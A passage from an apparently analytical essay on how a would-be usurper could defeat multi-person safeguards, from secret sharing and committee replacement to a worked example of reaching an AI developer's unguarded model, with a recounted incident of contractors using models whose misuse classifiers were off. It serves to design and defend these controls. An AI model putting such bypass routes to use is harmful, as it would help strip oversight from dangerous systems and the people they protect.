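A small committee is therefore much harder to recruit from than the simple formula suggests, unless the usurper can replace the people who refuse. When he needs three of five members, there is a 40% chance that somebody reports him. In another 47% of cases, he runs out of people to ask and nobody reports him, so the committee may include one or two of his recruits without the organisation knowing.

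People who refuse to join but stay silent still know about the plot. If seven people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in any month, the plot has a 43% chance of staying secret for a year. The formula leaves out this risk, which grows the longer a usurper has to wait for the right moment.

### Answers that depend on one another

The formula treats each answer as independent, but keyholders may share loyalties. Suppose the usurper is equally likely to face a sympathetic committee, where acceptances make up 95% of all acceptances and reports, and a hostile one, where they make up 55%. The average is still 75%, but his chance of getting five recruits from unlimited candidates rises from 24% to 41%. He can also approach his friends first. If each accepts with probability *a* = 0.9 and reports him with probability *r* = 0.01, he gets three recruits 97% of the time.

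Reports can also depend on one another. In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018) note that victims who fear retribution may report a crime only if other victims of the same person also come forward. A keyholder who has received an improper suggestion from the chief executive is in much the same position. Arun and colleagues propose an escrow, run by several parties, that keeps an allegation secret until enough matching ones arrive. Revealing it earlier would require at least a majority of those parties to cooperate.

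An escrow has a drawback when the crime is still in progress, because the first report no longer stops it. If the escrow waits for two matching reports and people report no more often than before, the usurper's chance of getting three recruits from an unlimited pool of candidates rises from 42% to 74%. The escrow would have to raise the reporting rate from 10% to about 23% to make up for the delay. An escrow is probably worth having where people would otherwise say nothing, but an organisation could let each keyholder choose between the escrow and an immediate report.

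### Reports that nobody acts on

Frederic Whitehurst objected to unscientific forensic tests while working at the FBI. According to *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), his superiors ignored several hundred letters he wrote to them between 1992 and 1997. The scandal became public in 1998. A later official review found that at least 26 of the bureau's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

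A report that nobody believes has the same effect as silence. If only half of reports lead to action, the effective value of *r* falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the chance of getting three recruits rises from 42% to 63%. If all reports go to the usurper or to someone he can dismiss, the effective value of *r* is zero.

Usurpers can also lower *r* by hinting. A keyholder who hears "we may need to move quickly one day, and I hope I can count on you" has little to report, and the usurper learns something from the reply. An organisation can respond by requiring keyholders to report any private conversation about how they might use their keys, however innocent it seems, so that they can report without accusing anyone. It can also stage occasional approaches and count how many keyholders report them. This would give a rough estimate of *r*, although people who suspect a test will report more readily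 than people who hear the same words from a friend.

### Evidence on group size

Economists have studied how group size affects collusion in laboratory markets, where volunteers play rival sellers. The sellers earn most as a group if they all restrict production to keep the price high, but each can gain by producing a little more. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) found some collusion between two sellers. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as they would if each seller pursued only their own interests, and groups of four or five never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 participants and found that collusion fell from two sellers to three and again from three to four.

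These results concern tacit collusion, in which sellers cooperate without discussing it. Plotters do talk, so the results don't show that a plot needing four people is likely to break down. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), letting sellers communicate raised profits whatever the number of firms, and the size of the gain did not change steadily with group size. A disloyal plotter can also send the others to prison, while a disloyal seller only takes some of their profit. The experiments are some evidence that larger groups find it harder to cooperate, but they give us almost no information about *r*.

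Grimes tried to measure leaks directly. In his model, *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one does so is *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. He uses this as the yearly rate of leaks, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is

1 − exp(−*φt*).

He estimated *p* from three American scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did:

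| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes deliberately used high headcounts, which make people look better at keeping secrets. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people soon fail even with the lowest value of *p*.

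The model is much less useful for a plot of five. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the agency's entire workforce, when the number who knew might have been in the hundreds or even tens. This guess largely determines the result for a small group:

| People assumed to have known about PRISM | Chance that a plot of five leaks within ten years |
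|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.02% |
| 300 | 2% |
| 30 | 18% |

Robbins also points out that all three secrets came out and that none of the groups had only 10 or 20 members. Leaving out secrets that were kept makes people look worse at keeping them than they are, but the inflated headcounts have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The original paper also miscalculated the risk when the number of conspirators changed over time. Grimes multiplied the current leak rate by the time elapsed, when he should have added up the rates for each period. Some of his graphs therefore showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, even though a secret stays exposed once it is out. Grimes fixed the equation in *Correction* (2016) and noted that his conclusions had assumed a constant number of people. The corrected model still uses a probability as a rate, so *φ* can never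 exceed one leak a year. Under this model, even a million conspirators would have about a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year. This limit hardly affects the results for small groups, but it is another reason not to take the numbers literally.

A plot to seize power also differs from these scandals in when people are likely to talk. The version of the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* assumes that each conspirator's chance of leaking stays the same over time. But keyholders are probably more likely to report a plot when someone first asks them to join, and again when they realise it is about to happen.

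### Evidence from a leaked key

A report is more convincing with proof, which some cryptographic schemes can provide. Suppose two holders under a 3-of-5 rule sell a program that contains their shares and rebuilds the key for any buyer who adds a third. Traceable secret sharing lets an investigator who obtains the program identify the sellers by running it on chosen inputs, without examining its code. The scheme also prevents a dishonest investigator from framing an honest holder.

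*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that sellers could easily build programs that defeated all the earlier schemes, and introduced stronger ones. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proved an impossibility result for tracing programs that remember previous runs, since such a program could detect that it was being tested and stop working.

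The more serious limit is that tracing can expose a plot that is still short of the threshold but may fail once the plot has enough recruits. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (Qiao, Long and colleagues, 2026) considers only groups smaller than the threshold, because a group that reaches it can rebuild and leak the secret "without leaving a meaningful tracing target". In the earlier example, any three holders can rebuild the secret and give it to the usurper, and the number is 13 whichever three they were.

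Threshold traitor tracing avoids this limit in one situation, where *k* or more holders sell a program that decrypts messages. In ordinary schemes, the sellers could include a master key that identifies none of them, or work out other holders' shares and frame them. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, designs the keys so that any working program can be traced to at least one of the people who made it.

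Their method needs a whistleblower to hand over the program. It also fails if the sellers keep the program and decrypt messages for the buyer on request, because they can shut the service down when they receive a suspicious message. A buyer who wants to profit from the messages may distrust such a service, since the sellers would read everything first. A usurper who needs one model file decrypted might not mind, and the decrypted file wouldn't identify the people who opened it.

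### Turning conspirators into witnesses

Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, try to ensure that someone in the plot always has evidence against someone else. Having the dealer sign every share would not be enough. The signature would let a holder prove that they had received a colleague's share, but conspirators would remove it. They could also use multiparty computation to rebuild the secret without showing one another their shares.

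The scheme prevents this by requiring a huge number of hash calculations to rebuild the secret. One computer can do them quickly, but conspirators who distrust one another would take far too long to do them jointly through multiparty computation. One conspirator therefore has to do them alone, and the record of those calculations is the evidence.

Dziembowski and colleagues prove that whenever holders learn the secret illegally, at least one of them can prove another's guilt. Nobody can frame a holder who followed the rules, even if the dealer and all the other holders conspire. In a follow-up, Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extend the protection to cases where conspirators use a trusted third party.

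Both versions assume that no large group of holders fully trust one another. Three close friends could pool their shares under a 3-of-5 rule, and none of them would want to use the evidence. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that if all the conspirators send their data to one leader, only the leader can inform on the others. A usurper who is a holder could be that leader, and he would be the least likely to use the proof, except perhaps to blackmail a recruit who wants to leave.

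In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues propose rewarding the first person to prove knowledge of the secret and penalizing everyone else. Each conspirator must therefore worry that another will report first. But the proof shows only that some group rebuilt the secret, not who was in it, so under a *k*-of-*n* rule the penalty also falls on holders who took no part in the plot.

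Conspirators race to report a plot only if at least two of them care about the money. If all but one of the *k* conspirators are fanatics who ignore penalties, the remaining one can join the plot, claim the reward and leave the innocent holders to pay. Gong and colleagues can protect the innocent holders by allowing fewer groups to act. With seven holders, they choose seven groups of three so that any two holders belong to exactly one group. If two members of a group inform, the third can then be identified.

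Allowing only the seven chosen groups to act makes it easier for absences to block action. Under an ordinary 3-of-7 rule, 35 groups of three can act, and it takes five absences to stop them all. With the seven chosen groups, three absences can be enough. In this example, the proof that nobody will collude also requires every holder to be self-interested, so the guarantee fails if even one is a fanatic. Gong and colleagues call the situation hopeless if *k* holders ignore penalties, because those holders can rebuild the secret whenever they like.

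### Evidence from contradictory orders

Members who sign contradictory orders also leave evidence, which the recovery method described earlier uses to expel them. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *BFT Protocol Forensics* that whether this evidence exists can depend on details that make no difference to a protocol's ordinary safety.

In a committee of seven that runs PBFT with signed messages, a contradiction exposes at least three culprits, provided no more than four members are corrupt. One honest member's records can be enough to prove their guilt. Another version of PBFT sometimes replaces signatures with faster codes that two members create with a shared key. An outsider cannot tell which of the two made a given code, and Sheng and colleagues show that investigators may therefore be unable to prove anyone's guilt. They also show that protocols that rely on deadlines and need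 only 2*f* + 1 members can expose at most one culprit.

It is harder to prove that someone blocked a decision, because a missing message may only be late. Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues (2025) note in *Accountable Liveness* that suitable protocols can identify culprits after a contradiction even if all but two members are corrupt. They prove that a protocol with the usual guarantees can identify members who block a decision only if fewer than half the members are corrupt and messages are unreliable less than half the time. In a committee of seven with a quorum of five, three members who refuse to use an off-switch may therefore leave proof of their refusal, but four can always claim that the network delayed their messages.

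### Who would punish a successful plotter

Someone has to act on all of this evidence. Dziembowski and colleagues assume a judge who is always honest, and suggest a program on a blockchain that confiscates a culprit's deposit when it receives valid proof. Once the usurper had taken over the courts, proof that needs a prosecutor would be of little use, but such a program could still work if he did not also control the blockchain.

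Evidence is most useful before the plot succeeds. A keyholder who reports being approached does so while the usurper still needs more approvals. Traitor tracing can begin only after the conspirators have built their program, and proof of a contradiction exists only after they have signed both orders. If an action takes effect 72 hours after approval and investigators need a week to assess a report, an accurate report made on the last day will come too late to stop the action.

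Whoever receives reports should be able to suspend the action while they investigate, and the suspected usurper must not be able to dismiss them. If the suspect is the chief executive, this rules out the company's own lawyers and security staff, and may rule out the board if the chief executive controls it. The power to suspend can be abused, since one false report could delay a legitimate decision. A suspension could therefore expire after a few days unless a second independent person renews it, and it should never prevent anyone from using an off-switch.

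## Keeping the count valid as people and rules change

A usurper who fears being reported can take his time. He might steal one key this year, win over a keyholder next year and get a friend appointed when somebody retires. A count that was right when the safeguard began can be wrong a few years later, even if *k* hasn't changed.

### Adversaries who choose, and adversaries who move

Static corruption, in which the adversary chooses its targets in advance, is much easier to withstand than adaptive corruption, in which it chooses them after learning who matters. *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) illustrates the difference with a dealer who splits a secret among a small random group, all of whom must cooperate to rebuild it, and then publishes their names.

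Suppose a company picks three of its 100 employees this way, and a usurper can corrupt any ten. The scheme is secure against a static adversary, who has to choose his ten before the draw, because the chance that they include all three holders is about one in 1,350. It is useless against an adaptive adversary, who can read the list first and corrupt those three. This matters because colleagues usually know who an organisation's keyholders are.

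*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced an adversary that can move between machines. It controls only a limited number at any moment, but may eventually have controlled all of them. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief could copy one share, withdraw, and return a few months later for another, until he had the three shares needed to recover the key, without ever controlling more than one machine at a time.

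Suppose a thief has an independent 10% chance each month of copying any given share. After a year, he has a 72% chance of having any particular share and an 86% chance of having at least three of the five. If the shares changed every month, so that old ones could not be combined with new ones, he would need to copy three in the same month, and his chance of doing so within the year would fall to about 10%.

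### New shares of the same secret

In 1995, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, showed how holders can change their shares without changing the secret or bringing it together. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the secret was 13 and the shares were points on 13 + 10*x* + 2*x*², keeping only remainders after dividing by 17. A refresh works as follows:

1. Each holder picks a random curve whose value at *x* = 0 is zero, such as 3*x* + 5*x*². This is a fresh sharing of the number zero.
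2. Each holder privately sends every colleague the value of that curve at the colleague's number, and keeps the value at their own.
3. Each holder adds all five values to their old share, then erases the old share and the values.

If the five curves add up to 9*x* + 7*x*², the shares change like this:

| Holder | Old share | Total of the five values | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
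| 2 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

The new shares lie on 13 + 2*x* + 9*x*², which still has the value 13 at *x* = 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can check this with the same weights as before: 3·7 − 3·2 + 15 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17. Suppose a thief copied 8 and 7 from the first two holders before the refresh, and 15 from the third afterwards. The same calculation gives him 3·8 − 3·7 + 15 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17, and his three numbers contain no information about the secret.

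A saboteur could ruin the secret by choosing a curve that does not start at zero. Holders can detect this by checking published numbers, the same way they catch a dishonest dealer. If a holder complains about a bad value, the sender has to reveal what they sent, so everyone can see which of the two is lying.

In Herzberg and colleagues' example of a secret that must last five years, weekly refreshes give an attacker one week instead of five years to corrupt enough holders. Anyone corrupted during a refresh counts as corrupted both before and after it. If a holder loses a share, the others can restore it. They disguise their own shares by adding curves that equal zero at that holder's number, so the missing share is unchanged, and send that holder the results. Without such repairs, an adversary could destroy the key by wiping out three of the five shares over several years.

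All this depends on people erasing their old shares, which still work with one another. The numbers 8, 7 and 10 still give 13 after any number of refreshes. Ostrovsky and Yung state that protection against a mobile adversary is impossible unless machines can erase part of their memory. Canetti and colleagues doubt that anyone can rely on erasure, since people keep records of their passwords, computers save snapshots of their memory, and nobody can prove that they no longer know something. Three retired keyholders with old backups could therefore rebuild a key years after they left.

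If the key is for signing, the organisation can replace it and set its servers to reject the old one, which also reduces the harm from a leak. A new key doesn't protect an encrypted model that somebody has already copied, because the old key still decrypts the copy.

### Handing over to a new committee

A similar method can transfer a secret to different people. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026), a design for key-holding services that must run for years, has each member of the old group multiply their share by its weight and split the result among the new members. In the example, holders 1, 2 and 3 would split the numbers 4, 11 and 15, which add up to 30 and so leave a remainder of 13. If the new rule is 4 of 7, each holder splits their number using a curve that takes four points to determine, and each new member adds up the three pieces they receive. This raises the threshold from three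 to four without anyone seeing the secret.

The same procedure can lower the threshold. Three holders who think they are carrying out a routine handover could pass the key to a committee whose members can each use it alone. The holders need to know the new threshold and the new members' names before they take part.

Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues point out in *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* that earlier schemes for changing committees don't specify how members are chosen and just assume that few enough of the new members are corrupt. In a human organisation, that may be the assumption most likely to fail.

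### People do not reboot

Refreshing shares deals with stolen keys but not with disloyal keyholders, who remain disloyal when they receive new shares. Herzberg and colleagues assume that administrators can expel an intruder by restarting a machine with clean software. Benhamouda and colleagues consider a participant "magically recovered" once the adversary has left it alone for a full period. But a keyholder who has joined a plot does not become honest again just because the usurper stops contacting them.

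Ostrovsky and Yung require machines to recover at least as fast as the adversary infects them, and they describe the alternative as hopeless. For keyholders, the nearest thing to recovery is replacement. Suppose each honest member of a 3-of-5 committee has an independent 2% chance of becoming corrupt in any year, and every replacement is honest:

| What happens to corrupted keyholders | Chance that at least three are corrupted |
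|---|---|
| All recover within a year, as in the models | 0.008% |
| Members serve five years, and one leaves each year | 0.16% |
| Members serve ten years, and one leaves every two years | 1.0% |
| Nobody leaves for ten years | 4.6% |

The last three figures are for the moment just before somebody leaves, or for the end of the ten years. The 2% is invented, but the differences between the rows show how much the assumption of recovery improves the models' results. For an organisation that refreshes its keys every week but never changes its keyholders, the first row applies to theft and the last row to disloyalty.

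### Replacement in the wrong direction

The table also assumes that replacement keyholders are honest. In Herzberg and colleagues' model, administrators need to be trusted only to install the right programs and public keys. The people who appoint keyholders have far more power, and one of them may be the usurper.

A chief executive who fills one seat a year with a friend controls three of five seats after three years, without winning over any existing member. Raising *k* to four delays him by a year. If he can dismiss members at will, it may delay him by only a few hours. He doesn't even need to recruit the new members as accomplices if he chooses people who do as he asks.

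The number of people needed to change the membership can matter more than *k*, as with the two administrators who could rewrite the list of keyholders. If any three members can vote to replace a colleague, an attacker who recruits three members can take over a 4-of-5 committee.

A usurper could also exploit vacancies. Many committees act by a majority of serving members, so someone who can dismiss members but not appoint them could remove two of the five and lower the number of approvals needed from three to two. Always requiring three approvals avoids this, though dismissals could then make an off-switch harder to use.

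When members name their own successors, the corrupt share of a committee can grow even if no honest member is ever corrupted. Suppose honest members choose at random from a pool in which 10% of people are corrupt, while corrupt members always choose other corrupt people. If 10% of the first committee is corrupt, the average corrupt share rises to 19% after one complete change of membership, 27% after two and 52% after six.

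Benhamouda and colleagues stop this build-up by choosing new nominators by lottery for each handover. The nominators hold no shares themselves. A corrupt group still gets two chances at each seat, because one of its members may be the nominator or may be picked by an honest one. If 29% of the pool is corrupt, corrupt members fill almost half the seats (0.29 + 0.71 × 0.29), the most their main scheme can tolerate.

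### Expiry dates, delays and terms of office

A usurper can collect approvals over time, just as a thief collects shares. Attackers used stored approvals at Drift and a forgotten permission at Ronin, all of which should have lapsed. If the usurper can trick keyholders as often as the thief copied shares, making approvals lapse every month cuts his chance of having three within a year from 86% to about 10%. But keyholders then have to reapprove long-running work every month, and they may stop reading requests they have seen before.

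Changes to the list of keyholders need a delay as well. Ahmadvand and colleagues determined how soon seven bridge thefts followed a privileged change, such as a new owner or a new set of signers. In four, the money left within an hour, so an alert alone would have come too late. They recommend delaying every such change and using separate keys for stopping the bridge and moving its funds. Their highest rating for upgrades requires a 48-hour delay, though they say the exact figure is a matter of judgement.

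A delay also protects a corrupt keyholder whom the organisation wants to remove. The organisation can avoid this by suspending people immediately and delaying only appointments, provided that *k* stays fixed. This works well for approving dangerous changes but poorly for an off-switch, because the usurper could suspend the people about to use it.

The same tension arises when a keyholder goes silent. Prost notes that systems which pass on a cryptocurrency key after its owner has been inactive for some time can do so wrongly if the owner is only travelling or in hospital. A longer wait avoids this but delays every legitimate handover. An organisation that automatically replaces unreachable keyholders must also choose how long to wait, and a usurper may be able to make somebody unreachable.

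Staggered terms prevent anyone from replacing the whole committee at once. They work best if no single appointer stays long enough to fill *k* seats. Compared with five-year terms, ten-year terms roughly double the time a chief executive needs to fill three of five seats. However, they also raise the chance of three independent corruptions in the table from 0.16% to 1.0%. Dividing appointments between separate bodies gives similar protection without ten-year terms.

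### Choosing keyholders by lot

An adaptive usurper cannot target people before it knows who they are. *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016), the design of a cryptocurrency network, uses this against an adversary who can corrupt any user instantly. For each step of a decision, every user's computer privately works out whether that user has won a lottery. Each winner sends a single message with proof of winning. The adversary then knows who the winners are, but they have finished their work, and other people carry out the next step.

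When the keyholders are people, choosing them by lottery can greatly increase the number a usurper must recruit. Suppose a company has 60 qualified reviewers and draws five for each request, three of whom must approve. The usurper would need only three recruits if the panel were permanent, but with a new draw each time he needs 30 of the 60 to have an even chance of a majority on the panel. Each person he approaches might also report him.

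The usurper needs fewer recruits if he can try repeatedly. Ten recruits give him a 2.9% chance of success on any one draw, but a 52% chance over 25 draws. Benhamouda and colleagues allow for an adversary who can rerun the lottery a huge number of times, so they use very large committees, averaging 1,556 seats if 10% of the pool is corrupt and 7,759 if 20% is. A company would do better to limit how often anyone can resubmit a refused request. Sending the request back to the same panel avoids a new draw, but by then the usurper knows whom to approach.

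The draw must also be hard to rig. Chen and Micali warn that if it depended on the latest list of payments, an adversary controlling only a thousandth of the users could adjust a payment until the lottery chose one of those users as leader, every time. They base the draw on a separate number that the adversary cannot influence. Similarly, an executive's assistant who draws the names in private can rig the result, and is therefore effectively a keyholder.

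Above all, random selection assumes that the pool is mostly honest. Chen and Micali require at least two-thirds of the users, or of the money, to be honest. The lottery passes on whatever corruption the pool contains:

| Share of the pool that is corrupt | Chance of a corrupt majority on a panel of 5 | On a panel of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.0001% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% | 2.6% |
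| 60% | 68% | 83% |

Larger panels help while most of the pool is honest and do harm once most of it is corrupt. If all 60 reviewers depend on the chief executive for their jobs, choosing a panel from them by lot does not make them independent. Few people may be able to judge a training run, which would limit how far the company can widen the pool.

Wang (2019), in *Another Look at ALGORAND*, objects that secrecy depends on the winners wanting to keep it. An attacker could offer to pay anyone who comes forward after being selected and before acting. Algorand also requires users to destroy each signing key after using it, but Wang sees no reason why they would, since they might sell it later. Wang also describes an attack by early members. If a network had 30 founders and now has 100 users, an adversary who corrupts all the founders stays below the one-third limit, yet the founders could write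 a false history starting from when they were the only members. The defence is to destroy the old keys, which has the same weakness as erasing old shares.

Wang assumes that almost everyone would take a good enough bribe, which is probably too pessimistic for carefully chosen staff. Keeping keyholders' names secret, even from one another, also prevents them from warning each other and prevents outsiders from checking whether they share an employer or a friend.

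### When joining depends on who else has joined

In these models, even an adversary who can corrupt anyone at any time stays within a fixed fault bound. Corruption comes from outside, and one keyholder's corruption does not make others more willing to be corrupted.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled people who each join an action, such as a riot, once a certain number of others have joined. He called that number the person's threshold, but "joining point" avoids confusion with *k*. If 100 people have joining points of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 take part. If someone with a joining point of 2 replaces the person with a joining point of 1, the first person starts and nobody follows.

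The same can happen on a committee of five:

| Joining points | How many join |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 (the second committee in a crisis) | 5 |

The first two committees have average joining points of 2 and 2.2, so interviews would reveal hardly any difference between them. Yet under a 3-of-5 rule, the second is safe and the first is not, and one routine replacement of a member could turn either committee into the other. If a crisis makes everyone slightly more willing to join, lowering each joining point above zero by one, the second committee goes from one corrupted member to five.

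A usurper who exaggerates his support, as a briber might, can have the same effect as a crisis. If each member of the second committee believes there is one more recruit than there really is, the two people with joining points of 2 will join after the first, and the others will follow them. Approval software can make this harder by hiding who has approved until everyone has decided. Keyholders can also expose the lie by asking one another, if they dare to raise the subject.

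Nobody can measure joining points accurately, and people may not know their own. A defender can still make a cautious estimate by asking how many keyholders would approve in an emergency if they believed *k* − 1 others already had. In the second committee, even before the crisis, three members would join if they believed two others had, and three is enough to act under a 3-of-5 rule.

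## A worked count for a safeguard at an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer keeps a version of its most capable model that has no guardrails, so that safety staff can test what the model might do in the wrong hands. At least four of seven approvers must consent before anyone uses it. Three of the seven report to an executive who is not an approver. Two administrators can change the list of approvers if they act together, and one of them reports to the same executive.

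The executive wants the model's help in seizing power and, on paper, needs four recruits. Listing every route to the model, as before, gives a much smaller number:

| Route | Who must act | How many of them can be the executive's subordinates | Recruits needed if subordinates comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the use | Any 4 of 7 approvers | 3 | 1 |
| Change the list of approvers | Both administrators | 1 | 1 |

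By either route, the executive has to persuade only one outsider, meaning anyone who reports to somebody else.

The count is based on the cautious assumption that subordinates do as they are told. If each subordinate independently has an 80% chance of complying, there is only a 51% chance that all three approvers comply, compared with 80% for the one administrator. The administrators' route therefore depends less on obedience. But on that route there is only one outsider the executive could try to persuade, compared with a choice of four on the approvers' route.

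### Two repairs that work only together

As in the earlier example, raising the threshold to 7 of 7 would not help, because the administrators could still replace everyone on the list.

The company could instead allow at most one approver to report to the executive, directly or through other managers, and give two of the seats to people in other departments. It could also require the usual four approvals for any change to the list, and a 72-hour delay before the change takes effect. The administrators would still edit the list, but could no longer authorise changes.

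The table compares these options, assuming each approver has a 10% chance of being unavailable, or 25% for the two new ones, who have other jobs.

| Arrangement | Recruits needed to get approval | Recruits needed to change the list | Smallest number | Chance that too few approvers are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 7 of 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 52% |
| At most one approver under the executive | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9% |
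| Four approvals and a delay for list changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Both repairs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |

Either repair alone leaves the other route open. With both, the executive has one compliant approver and must recruit three others. Changing the list no longer reduces the number of recruits needed, but it would make the gain permanent, because whoever controlled the new list could approve every later request. Because of the delay, the three approvers outside the plot have time to notice.

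The repairs also make recruitment riskier for the executive. With the invented rates used earlier, 30% of the people approached accept and 10% report the approach. If subordinates comply, the executive's chance of finding enough recruits before somebody reports him falls from 69% to 19%.

### What the repairs cost

Under the original rule, blocking both routes took four approvers and one administrator. Since the executive's subordinates would comply, all five outsiders had to refuse. After the repairs, any four of the six outside approvers can block both routes.

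The number needed to block has therefore fallen from five to four, which also makes legitimate work easier to stop. Four approvers who disliked a testing programme could always refuse its requests, but the administrators could have replaced them. Now nobody can replace them without the approvers' consent.

Absences cause a smaller problem. If a team makes 250 requests a year, about two will be delayed because too few approvers are available, up from fewer than one.

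Empty seats could be much more serious. If four approvers left at once, the other three could neither approve a request nor fill the vacancies. Under the original rule, the two administrators could have appointed replacements the same day. The company could let its board fill the seats after giving the remaining approvers 30 days' notice, but that would add a new route. If the executive could win a board majority with two recruits, the overall count would fall to two.

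### When the usurper is the chief executive

If all seven approvers are employees, they ultimately report to the chief executive. If they comply, the chief executive needs no recruits before or after the repairs. Keeping the count at three would require at least six approvers whom the chief executive cannot dismiss or reward.

Few companies would give outsiders six of seven seats. A company could instead appoint four independent outsiders and three employees, and require that three of the four required approvals come from outsiders. The chief executive would again need three recruits. But any two outsiders could block a request, and if each were unavailable 25% of the time, too few would be available for 26% of requests. A company might accept that for a rare and dangerous action, but probably not for daily testing.

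### How one developer's published rules compare

Anthropic requires two people to agree before anyone can access the weights of its most capable models. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically. Some changes to security system code need additional reviews.

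This control makes a thief who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. It is weaker against an executive if both people report to him, and Anthropic does not specify whether they may share a manager. If the invented developer used the same rule for its weights, two people could reach the model without the four approvals. The count would then be at most two, or zero if both were compliant subordinates.

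The number of people entitled to take part also matters. The recommendations in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, include authorising fewer people to access weights, according to a summary in RAND's newsletter. If any two of 50 people can obtain access together, 1,225 pairs can act. Cutting the group to ten leaves 45 pairs, although the usurper still needs only two people.

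Anthropic did not design its 2025 security standard to stop a plot like the one in the example. In May 2025, it changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope. The term covers anyone who has continuous access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard's scope therefore excludes a subordinate who could request access for the executive.

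Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a much higher goal for the whole industry. It would apply once AI could replace a developer's entire research staff or had helped to double the pace of AI progress. The policy recommends that by then even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". The policy also mentions unauthorised changes to models and internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products.

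Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its own plan relies more on monitoring. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all critical development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It thinks AI could plausibly reach the level described in the policy as soon as early 2027.

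Monitoring can make a plot more likely to be discovered, though it doesn't increase the number of approvals needed. It works against the executive in the example only if alerts reach someone he cannot overrule.

Anthropic's decision rules also give the chief executive considerable power. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and approve the resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report.

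These rules govern company decisions rather than technical access, so they don't show how many people can run a model without guardrails. But a chief executive who wanted the wrong answer on a routine decision would need only the officer's agreement. Changing the policy itself is harder because the board must approve the change after consulting the trust.

The policy's standards for outside reviewers could also help a company choose independent approvers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their organisations should not depend entirely on Anthropic and its competitors for income. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

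### Guardrails that are settings

A guardrail may be software that runs alongside a model, so a "model without guardrails" isn't necessarily a separate file that a company can lock away. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are programs that detect and block harmful exchanges, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. When two models share the same weights, an approval rule has to cover the settings and accounts that determine which protections apply.

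Accounts can also give people access that nobody intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that an outsider reported to Anthropic in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, running without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights.

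The contractors are not known to have wanted power, and they reached only one model, which lacked one kind of protection. A count based on official approvals would still not have included them, because they needed nobody's approval. A similar flaw at the invented developer would reduce the number of recruits needed to zero until somebody found it.

The count should also include outside partners. Anthropic has set requirements for partners that run its pre-release models without cyber safeguards. If a partner can run such a model with one manager's permission, the developer's 4-of-7 rule does not protect that copy.

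### Where a trained safeguard differs from a cryptographic one

Nobody can yet prove that a model's refusals are secure in the way that Shamir's shares are provably secret. Developers train the model to refuse or train classifiers to block harmful exchanges, and then test how often people get past these safeguards.

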